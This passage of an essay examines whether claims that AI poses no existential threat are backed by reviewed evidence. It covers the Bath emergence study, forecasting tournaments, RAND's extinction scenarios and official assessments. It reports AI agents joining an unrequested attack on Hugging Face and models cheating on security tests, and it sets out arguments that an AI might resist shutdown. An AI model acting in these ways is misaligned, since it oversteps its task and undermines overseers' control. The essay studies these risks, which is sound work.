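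The weak step is inferring that a model is harmless because it needs instructions. An instruction can state a goal without stating the means. Someone who tells an AI to get the highest possible score on a test, for example, has not said whether it may cheat. A person could also give harmful instructions. Bath treats misuse as a separate problem, but if someone used AI to design a virus that killed most of humanity, the result would be just as catastrophic even though the model lacked autonomy.

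Tayyar Madabushi adds that a completely different technology might one day pose an existential threat, but that there is "no indication that this is likely or even possible". Experiments on language models can't support a claim about other technologies.

| Claim | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Without examples in the prompt, models showed almost no emergent abilities | Lu and colleagues | Tested |
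| In-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge explain the apparent emergent abilities | Lu and colleagues | Inferred from the tests |
| The findings also hold for more complex models that hallucinate, such as GPT-4 | Lu and colleagues | Inferred by extending the results to other models |
| Larger models are highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills | University of Bath | Added: a forecast |
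| The models are inherently controllable, predictable and safe | University of Bath | Added: the tests measured how well models did tasks, not whether people could control them |
| The models pose no existential threat | University of Bath, Tayyar Madabushi | Added: this also depends on misuse and on how people deploy the models |
| Regulation based on existential threats would be premature | Tayyar Madabushi | Added: a policy judgement |
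| Nothing indicates that a different technology could pose such a threat | Tayyar Madabushi | Added: outside the subject of the study |

Bath's conclusion may still have been right about the chatbots of the time. If they could not plan or reason without detailed help, they were very unlikely to take over anything on their own. But that argument covers only one route to catastrophe and one generation of systems, while the announcement was about language models in general.

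News sites then made the added claims look more like findings. Tayyar Madabushi had told the press office that the "prevailing narrative" about AI as a threat holds back useful technology. DailyAI presented his remark as something the researchers "conclude from their investigation". IFLScience used the university's claim as the title of its article, *AI models like ChatGPT do not pose an existential threat to humanity*. Readers of either article could reasonably have thought that the conference's reviewers had approved its claim.

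### Whether new abilities are predictable

The word "predictable" in Bath's announcement relates to a separate dispute over sudden jumps in models' abilities. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that these jumps mostly come from strict scoring. If a test gives no credit for nearly right answers, a model can improve steadily for a long time and still score close to zero. With partial credit, the improvement looks smooth.

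People have also used this paper for reassurance. *Why science fiction scenarios of AI's emergent behavior*, a letter on a DeepLearning.AI website, cites it and confidently claims that people would see trouble coming "from far away". Early warning requires more than smooth test scores, because somebody has to measure the right ability and be willing to act on the result.

Berti and colleagues doubt that partial credit removes the jumps. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets most of the credit because only one digit is wrong, although the answer is off by 7,000. On some tasks, such as translating from French to English, scores jump even with partial credit.

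Two newer studies may explain part of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models of each size on counting and addition, starting each from different random settings. Near the critical size, some models learned the task and others failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose smoothly with size, so developers might be able to forecast the odds of an ability appearing but not whether their next model will have it. Sun and Wang examined two collections of public models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp jump on any of twelve tests. The evidence that abilities grow gradually is better than the alarming examples suggest, but it doesn't justify the phrase "inherently predictable".

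### Old models and new claims

Samuel Bowman had already described the problem of applying results from old models to new ones in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), a peer-reviewed paper. He uses the example of a 2017 study that added misleading text to reading comprehension questions. The best system tested scored 81 on the original questions and 39 on the altered ones. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 on the altered questions, but researchers continued to cite the 2017 result as a weakness of "current" systems.

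Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers that analysed language models at a 2021 conference, and none covered a model released after the summer of 2019. He doesn't blame the researchers, because good analysis takes time, but anyone who reads such papers alongside the latest product announcements will be comparing the failures of older models with the successes of newer ones. He worries that this leaves people unprepared for more capable systems, and he quotes Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars as an example of complacency.

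The ACL paper has the same problem. Lu and colleagues had posted a preprint by September 2023, and the model families they tested included GPT-3, from 2020. Since then, companies have built reasoning models, which are trained further by trial and error and work through a problem in steps before answering. One of them, OpenAI's o3, scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. Berti and colleagues question whether the 2024 findings are still relevant given such models.

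Lu and colleagues could fairly reply that high scores don't refute their theory, which concerns where abilities come from. Reasoning models also needed new training methods as well as greater size. But this defence narrows the finding to the claim that enlarging the models of 2023 would not by itself have produced reasoning. The public heard the broader claim that language models had no potential to master new skills without explicit instruction.

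Later work also counts against Gurevych's confidence that people can control how models learn. Berti and colleagues describe research in which a small amount of bad training data, or tuning on one narrow task, made models misbehave much more widely. A developer who chooses the training data may therefore not know what the model will learn from it.

### The incident of July 2026

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to, and some took part after recognising that the attack was outside their task.

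This is strong evidence against the claim that language models are *inherently* controllable. Following their task did not keep OpenAI's agents within the limits people had set. The incident does not contradict the experiments of Lu and colleagues, who tested much weaker systems and measured something else. The incident may not be an isolated failure. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that in a recent study of cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time.

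The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents seem to have wanted a better test result, and Scientific American reports that the disclosed damage was limited. The incident does not show that AI systems could kill everyone or keep control against determined opposition. It does give a reason to raise two of the probabilities in the earlier illustration: that capable systems pursue aims their developers did not intend, and that people fail to stop them in time. How much to raise them is a matter of judgement, because the agents were in a test that rewarded breaking into software.

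Some commentators see the incident mainly as an engineering failure. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls it a systems problem more than an alignment problem (alignment means giving AI the goals its developers intend). If he is right, better isolation of test machines would prevent most repeats. But safety would then depend on companies isolating their systems properly, which is a weaker guarantee than the word "inherently" suggests.

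METR wants independent investigators to find out whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If investigators can usually trace it, and developers can then train it away, Gurevych's claim about controlling the learning process will have more support than it does now.

People who fear AI can also claim more than a report supports. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She labels this a personal opinion, and METR's findings include no way to measure it. She also expects that within six months, AI agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. At least one reader thought she meant a takeover within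 six months, and she later added an explanation. Both statements are Cotra's own and should not be attributed to METR.

### A checklist for comparing the two

Bowman asks anyone who reports a model's failure to say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether the test was designed to trick it. Readers need to check these points, among others, when a public claim cites a reviewed paper.

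1. Compare the scope. Write the paper's main finding next to the public claim and mark the words that appear only in the claim. "Controllable", "safe" and "existential" are in Bath's announcement but not in the abstract of the ACL paper.
2. List the systems tested, with their release dates, and check whether the claim extends to others. If it does, look for the reason given. For GPT-4, the reason was that it hallucinates too.
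3. Find the period that the claim covers. A test shows what a system did on a certain date, while "pose no existential threat" has no end date.
4. Compare the strength of the conclusions. "We found no evidence of it", "it is absent" and "it cannot happen" each need more support than the one before.

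## Forecasting tournaments, structured disagreements and official assessments

A claim about catastrophic AI risk can receive organised criticism without being published in a journal. Researchers can bring together people who disagree, pay them to persuade one another, and record their estimates before and after. Governments can ask a panel of specialists for an assessment and let other specialists comment on the draft. The value of such an exercise depends on who took part, who could object, what the organisers published, and whether anyone changed their mind.

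### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest exercise of this kind from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate short-range predictions in earlier tournaments. Hadshar swaps these two numbers in a summary co-written with the institute, but her table has AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80.

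In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview, Karger, the institute's research director, says it recruited experts by writing to universities, companies and think tanks, and about 500 people applied. He calls the result "in many ways" a convenience sample. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out a more specific problem, which they found in the full report: about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can, and many of them think AI is the greatest danger humanity faces. The experts were therefore probably more worried about AI than AI researchers in general.

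Participants began by forecasting alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, which the organisers later combined into mixed teams. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them.

Paying people for accuracy works well when the answer arrives soon. One common method, the Brier score, gives a forecaster a penalty of

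(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes that an event is 10% likely expects a penalty of 0.09 for saying so, 0.10 for saying 0%, and 0.25 for saying 50%, so honesty pays. The tournament used a rule with this property for short-range questions and set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030.

Scoring rules are much less useful for rare events. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes q but states p adds (p − q)² to their expected penalty. Stating a 0.38% risk while believing it is 3% would add only about 0.0007. For extinction by 2100, nobody could collect a bonus for a correct prediction either.

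For the long-range questions, the organisers therefore also paid participants for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. This method is called reciprocal scoring. Karger describes an experiment on short-range questions in which it improved ordinary people's forecasts about as much as paying for accuracy did. In the tournament, participants who scored well on it tended to give lower estimates of the risk. But the method rewards knowing what others think, and Hadshar points out that the superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small group who have often discussed forecasts together. The bonus did not apply to participants' own beliefs, which are the figures people usually quote.

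| Median estimate | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters did not treat catastrophic AI risk as absurd, although their 0.38% estimate for extinction could be cited to support a dismissal. They also gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, which implies at least 17 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. They thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters'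 estimates may be too high or too low.

### What four months of argument changed

The superforecasters' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from an initial 0.5% to a final 0.38%, while the AI experts' estimate fell from 6% to 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6. The ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' fell proportionally less, from 12 to about 8.

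Even this much convergence may not be due to persuasion. According to a reader of the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If five experts put the risk at 10% and six put it at 2%, the median is 2%. If two of the less worried experts then leave, the median rises to 10% without anyone changing their mind. Departures of worried experts could just as easily have lowered the median. Karger also mentions the news at the time as a possible cause, and he doesn't put much weight on the convergence.

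The tournament's results have since passed peer review. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, reports that neither side "materially moved" the other. The superforecasters' low estimate of 0.38% is therefore a published finding, unlike most similar public statements. Referees could check how the institute collected the estimate and what it concluded from it, but not whether the estimate is right.

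Karger and colleagues find it puzzling that participants barely changed their views if they were weighing evidence impartially, but less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. They support the second explanation by showing that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were. That overestimate is a reason to be wary of the believers' judgement, but it is not direct evidence about the danger. The superforecasters also barely changed their views, and may have been just as attached to them.

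The quality of the discussion probably didn't help. Karger read the exchanges as they happened and found some excellent, while others "felt like two 10-year-olds arguing". In some exchanges, an expert would rely on figures from *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. One participant who commented on the announcement recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback from mostly anonymous teammates. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in more depth.

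The teams left a record of their reasons, which most interviews don't provide. Sceptical participants argued that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task, that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Worried participants replied that an AI might act first to prevent people from shutting it down, that it could use engineered diseases, and that it might need to succeed only once. A reviewer could test several of these claims separately, especially those about logistics.

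Most of the disagreement between the sceptical superforecasters and the experts concerned what would happen once AGI existed, rather than when it would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption.

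The exact numbers may also be unreliable because small changes in a question can greatly change the answers. When the institute asked several hundred members of the public, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. The researchers then showed them the odds of familiar rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. When the researchers removed the rarest examples in later work, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only "very unlikely" both times. Karger had not tried this on experts or superforecasters, who are more used to small probabilities, so nobody knows how far their answers would have moved.

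### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by a wider margin. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened. The first three rows cover standard tests of language models.

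| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' better forecasts of AI progress only slightly support their higher estimates of extinction risk. As a rough illustration, someone who initially trusted the two groups equally would average their extinction estimates and get 1.7%. The experts had given these four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Treating that ratio of about 2.5 as the strength of the evidence would raise trust in the experts from 50% to about 72%, and the weighted average from 1.7% to 2.3%. Even this increase is generous,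 because the four outcomes all reflect the same rapid progress and should not count as separate successes.

It also assumes that people who are right about test scores will be right about extinction, and the institute found no sign of that. The correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk was close to zero. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, partly because both were too optimistic about climate technology and the experts were more so. The typical participant also did no better than a simple forecast of no change or a continuation of the current trend.

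Part of the reason is that people who disagreed about what would happen by the end of the century often made similar forecasts for 2024, so the outcomes couldn't show who was right. A high score in mathematics is evidence about whether AI will become powerful, which is one step towards catastrophe, but it is little evidence about what goals such a system would have or whether people would stop it. These results give good reason to revise a dismissal that depended on AI remaining incompetent, but less reason to revise one that depended on the difficulty of killing eight billion people.

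More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts put it at 9%.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller and more intensive method, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023 it brought together eleven people who thought an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was very unlikely and eleven who thought it was a serious possibility. It published a summary of the study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, in 2024.

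The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Those on the other side were experts recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study and also funds AI safety work. This was a reasonable way to find people with strong and developed views, but the results don't show what experts as a whole believe. The sceptics worked a median of 80 hours, compared with 31 for the other side.

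At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of catastrophe and the median worried participant gave 25%. After eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants said their changes were unrelated to the arguments they had heard.

The institute thinks misunderstanding explains little of this, since each group could summarise the other's case well. One reader objected that the sceptics' summary left out a significant detail. The worried group had begun its own summary with the idea that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. If the sceptics assume the world will survive unless something unusual happens, and the worried group assumes it will perish unless several things go well, the two groups could read the same evidence and remain far apart.

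Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation without human help. The sceptics thought this only about 1% likely, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. The expected rise from this possibility is 1% of 0.9 percentage points, or less than a hundredth of a point, which is why even a question that both sides consider important is expected to narrow their disagreement only slightly. The institute calculated that one of the top cruxes would close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap on average.

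This at least makes the sceptics' position testable. Theoretical arguments generally did not change their minds, but they were willing to respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the kind of event they might consider, though it does not meet the crux's conditions by itself. A researcher could ask the same eleven people what they think now.

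The study located four main disagreements:

- how long AI will take to far exceed people in every relevant ability;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing everyone would still be difficult for a very advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

The groups were close on some other matters. Both thought that by 2100 AI would probably be better than people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work (the sceptics put the probability at 90%, the others at 88%). But the sceptics' median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the other group's was 2045. Some sceptics thought physical abilities would matter as much as mental ones, and expected that many tasks would still need people.

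The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or a severe drop in human well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Spread evenly, 30% over a thousand years is about 3.5% per century. Some of these outcomes are much milder than extinction, so the figure doesn't contradict the sceptics' 0.12%. But it does mean that the people the institute had selected for their low estimates would not have agreed that AI poses no serious danger. Many of them considered their own estimates worryingly high.

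### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out with an engineer and a mathematician to examine the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that the team started out sceptical because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to kill them all.

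The team chose not to put a probability on the outcome because they doubted that such numbers help policymakers. Instead, they assumed that an AI wanted to exterminate humanity and examined three ways it might try.

Vermeer judged nuclear weapons inadequate to cause human extinction. According to Vermeer, the world's more than 12,000 warheads could neither hit everyone nor irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Some people would probably survive and could rebuild.

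Disease was more plausible. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, far more than the few thousand Vermeer thinks humanity would need to recover. But the team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone infected, and that AI could spread it around the world quickly. The remaining difficulty would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves.

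Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic made each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Ordinary global warming would not do this, because people could move towards the poles. An AI would have to organise the production of these gases without anyone stopping it.

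Vermeer says that to succeed by any route, the AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep going after society had collapsed. He considers this immensely difficult but says that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident. He says it is "not absurd to say" that AI could one day kill everyone. He opposes halting AI development and recommends fewer nuclear weapons, tighter control of the powerful gases, better monitoring for pandemics and more research on AI safety.

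The study is among the best available tests of the sceptics' argument about logistics because it replaces a general impression of difficulty with quantities that a physicist or epidemiologist can check. But its scope is narrow. The team considered only complete extinction, so a nuclear war that killed most of humanity would count as a failure for the AI, and they did not ask whether an AI would try to cause extinction. The word "conclusively" also makes the original hypothesis very hard to refute, since any scenario involving future technology has some step that might not work.

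In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, which specialises in such risks, argues that extinction would no longer be difficult to cause once an AI was in charge. The AI could order some people to kill others, as rulers have done in past genocides, or have a few people make weapons under a false pretext, and it would have billions of years to finish. This is a good answer to anyone who imagines a single sudden attack, but it assumes that the AI has already taken lasting control, which is the part many sceptics doubt most. Such a takeover would be a catastrophe even if nobody died.

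RAND states in its research reports, for example in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), that all of them undergo "rigorous peer review". RAND runs that review itself, so it both employs the author and decides whether to publish the work. The process may well be stricter than a journal's, but readers have to rely on RAND's own assurance. Vermeer's magazine article is separate from these reports, and *Scientific American* labels it as opinion.

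### Official assessments

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, based at Stanford University, asks a new panel every few years to assess the state of the field. Its first report, in September 2016, found no reason to fear that AI was an imminent threat to humanity. The panel reasoned that nobody had built machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own, or was likely to in the near future.

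The Stanford panel's 17 members included Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, whose article on his survey of AAAI Fellows appeared the same month. The other members were also respected specialists and the statement was reasonable for its time, so this overlap doesn't discredit the report. But anyone who cites Brooks, Etzioni and the panel as three separate authorities is partly counting the same people twice. The panel was mainly asked to describe how AI might affect life in a typical North American city by 2030, in areas such as transport and health care. The word "imminent" limits the claim further, and a reader in 2026 cannot use it as a forecast for the rest of the century.

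A different panel wrote the second report, in 2021. The panel focused on present dangers such as disinformation, discrimination and too much faith in technical solutions, but also said that losing meaningful control of AI systems becomes a greater concern as they grow more capable and more embedded in society. The emphasis had shifted noticeably in five years, though some of the shift may be due to new members rather than new arguments.

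Governments set up the International AI Safety Report after a summit in Britain in 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and warns about catastrophic risk. More than 100 specialists contribute, and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations comments on drafts. Bengio and the writers have the final say, which might worry a sceptic, although the advisers to the first edition, in January 2025, included Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", as well as Geoffrey Hinton.

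That edition described the disagreement among experts over loss of control. Some considered it implausible, others thought it likely, and others saw a modest probability that deserved attention because the consequences would be so severe. The second edition, published in February 2026, still presents the likelihood as disputed. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), it also said that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios adds that AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, accessing real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

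A person who dismisses the risk could quote the sentence about existing systems accurately and still mislead people, because the assessment does not extend that claim to later systems. The assessment also predates the Hugging Face attack by five months. The attack doesn't refute the claim, since people regained control, but agents did act against a real company outside their task, so the date of the assessment is worth checking.

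The newest body is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. Its mandate is to summarise existing research every year without recommending particular policies, and it was due to present its first report at a meeting in Geneva in July 2026. It is too new to show whether criticism of one report changes the next. Because it relies on published research, it is also unlikely to give much weight to a case that sceptics make only in interviews.

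### Longino's conditions outside journals

Longino's four conditions for trustworthy agreement apply to these exercises as well as to journals.

| Exercise | Venue for criticism | Uptake | Shared standards | Equality of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament and follow-up | Mixed teams, then a journal | Little between the groups, but the institute reported both groups' errors | Precise questions, but no way to score 2100 | Both groups argued on equal terms, though half the experts left |
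| Paired study | Online discussion and calls | Very little on the risk itself | Agreed questions for 2030 | Equal numbers, but one side came through the funder and its circle |
| RAND study | RAND's own review, then public replies | The conclusion is more cautious than the hypothesis | Clear for extinction, unclear for "conclusively" | A team of three who began as sceptics |
| Stanford reports | Mostly within the invited panel | More concern about control in 2021 | No definition of "imminent" in years | Specialists by invitation |
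| International AI Safety Report | Advisers and national nominees comment on drafts | New editions can revise old findings | Published evidence, with disagreement stated | Broad membership, but the writers decide |
| UN panel | Meetings of member states | Too early to judge | Existing research, no policy advice | Members from many countries |

Equal authority, in Longino's sense, requires more than equal numbers, because participants can lose it by failing to respond to criticism. The sceptics in the paired study earned equal authority by this standard, since they worked more than twice as long as their opponents and named findings that would change their minds. People who dismiss the risk in interviews don't have to respond to criticism. LeCun told Axios in spring 2026 that extinction fears are wrong, and he did not have to explain why a group of mostly sceptical forecasters had put the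 chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity at 2%.

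## Deciding what a missing review shows

Suppose a thorough search finds no reviewed paper defending LeCun's claim, which Taylor reported in 2023, that an existential threat from AI is "preposterously ridiculous". Some people would count the lack of a paper against the claim. Others would say that nobody had a duty to write one, that no paper could have settled the matter, or that LeCun's record in AI makes one unnecessary.

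### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof is the duty of one side in a dispute to supply evidence. Sceptics usually place it on people who predict catastrophe. In the 2023 Munk Debate, LeCun listed earlier warnings about new technology that turned out to be wrong, such as Socrates' worry that writing would ruin people's memories. If most such alarms have been false, a new one needs good evidence. Thorstad makes a similar demand of anyone who predicts explosive growth in machine intelligence.

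Narayanan and Kapoor argue most directly, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that high estimates of AI risk carry a heavier burden of evidence than low ones. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence before taking the claim seriously. Their essay lists reasons why forecasters may overestimate the risk from AI and deliberately leaves out reasons why they may underestimate it. They explain in a footnote that people use high estimates to argue for laws that restrict freedom, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, so "the burden of evidence is thus asymmetric". They say they would examine low estimates just as closely if anyone used those to justify restrictions.

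On this view, a missing refutation needs no explanation. Researchers don't publish papers against every speculation, and one who spent a year refuting the alien landing would gain little from it. The comparison is not quite fair to people who worry about AI, because AI developers are spending billions of dollars to build the technology in question. But it explains why a busy researcher might think an interview answer is enough.

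It is reasonable not to believe a prediction of catastrophe until someone supports it, but a lack of support doesn't show that no catastrophe will happen. A jury can acquit someone without concluding that the person is innocent, and anyone who asserts innocence needs evidence. Confidently denying the risk is likewise a further claim that needs its own evidence.

Lohn (2026) offers a way to separate the two in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star is one side in six, the evidence against is two in six, and the other three are ignorance. Lohn suggests describing an expert's view of AI risk with the same three quantities. In the table, the first two rows are invented examples and the last two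 are Lohn's.

| View | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds belief | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Dismisses the risk | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Says 25% and claims no ignorance | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Says 25% but knows almost nothing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% |

The people in the first two rows agree that there is no evidence for a catastrophe, but only those in the second row claim to have strong evidence against one. Lohn recommends that policymakers ask experts separately how strong the evidence is that a disaster will happen and how strong it is that one will not. An interviewer could ask the second question of anyone who calls the risk absurd. The answers would still be guesses, and a government whose advisers report 99.6% ignorance would still have to decide what to do.

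The right decision depends on the stakes as well as the evidence, and institutions differ in where they place the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In *Science and Trans-Science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) describes a different rule for nuclear power in the United States. A company that wanted to build a reactor needed a licence, which required a board to find "reasonable assurance" of public safety. Objectors did not have to prove that the reactor would fail. If the evidence were equally poor on both sides, a company could go ahead under the first rule but would have to wait under the second.

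We cannot use science to choose between these rules. The more people a mistake could kill, the stronger the case for making the builder prove safety, but this reasoning needs a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if people treat extinction as almost infinitely bad, even a tiny probability of it will outweigh everything else. A sensible compromise would be to require more evidence for more burdensome precautions. A family will fit a smoke alarm without any sign that their house will burn down, but would want a much better reason to move out.

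### How well reviewed the warnings are

A sceptic can fairly ask whether the case for catastrophe has itself passed scientific review. Bareis and colleagues cite a 2015 survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, to show that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the literature. Even that survey appeared in the journal *Physica Scripta* as an "Invited Comment". The journal took seven months to accept it, so somebody may have reviewed it closely, but an invited article does not compete for publication in the usual way.

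The journal later published corrections to 33 of the more than 300 entries in the survey's reference list. Of these, 17 name only a blog, a wiki, or a personal or institute website. The 33 works are all by four writers and are not a random sample of the list. Two of the four, Ben Goertzel and Robin Hanson, have argued against parts of the case for catastrophe, so both sides relied on unreviewed writing.

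To find out how much reviewed work there was, McLean, Read and colleagues searched three databases in August 2020 for *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2021). They found 136 records and followed up the references in the articles they kept. Only 16 journal articles met their criteria. Eight were philosophical discussions, five used some kind of model, two assessed existing laws or standards, and one surveyed public opinion. The team excluded conference papers and books, and its search would have missed articles that discussed dangerous AI without using terms such as "artificial general intelligence" or "technological singularity". Four years later, Bareis and colleagues found 81 papers. The literature has probably grown, but the two totals can't show by how much because the searches used different terms and rules.

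The best-known public warning, the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, gives a referee even less to check. It is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and it gives no reasons. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, echoed it in a speech to the European Parliament. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, a warning that reaches lawmakers needs public justification.

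Individual estimates are no better documented. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) introduces the range of expert opinion with Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and LeCun, who supposedly thinks it is "effectively zero". Both citations are to posts on X, and the reference for LeCun also gives the figure as below 1%, a weaker claim.

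Anyone who trusts a dismissal less because it lacks review should therefore also trust Yampolskiy's 99% estimate less. Sceptics can't use the weakness of the warnings to support a denial.

Some reviewed papers now defend particular steps in the argument for catastrophe, so a critic can quote a premise and attack it, as Gallow and Thorstad have done. But a critic of LeCun's case would first have to assemble it from interviews, and LeCun could reasonably object to the result.

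### Questions that science cannot settle yet

Perhaps the demand for review is misplaced because no available evidence could settle the question. Weinberg coined "trans-scientific" for factual questions that people can state in scientific terms but science cannot answer.

One of his examples is low-level radiation. Experiments at high doses suggested that 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that standard-setting bodies then accepted, would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent if the effect was proportional to the dose. To test this directly with 95% confidence, researchers would have needed about eight billion mice.

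Another is the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which engineers put at about one in ten million per reactor per year. Somebody would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to expect one such accident. Engineers instead worked out which combinations of failed parts could cause an accident and calculated the probability from the parts' known failure rates. Weinberg distrusted the results because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor might fail. Estimates of AI risk that multiply the probabilities of several steps have the same weakness, and there are no tested failure rates to put into them.

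A letter in reply, also called *Science and Trans-Science*, points out that Weinberg mixes questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. AI risk includes both. Researchers can already test whether existing systems try to avoid being switched off. They may learn whether a safeguard that works on one generation of systems still works on the next. But the only direct test of what a superintelligence would do is to build one, and if the pessimists are right, nobody could repeat that test.

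Weinberg advised answering every question that science can answer before handing the rest to politics or formal hearings. So only the trans-scientific part of a dismissal is exempt from scientific review. For example, referees could already examine LeCun's claim about protective AI assistants.

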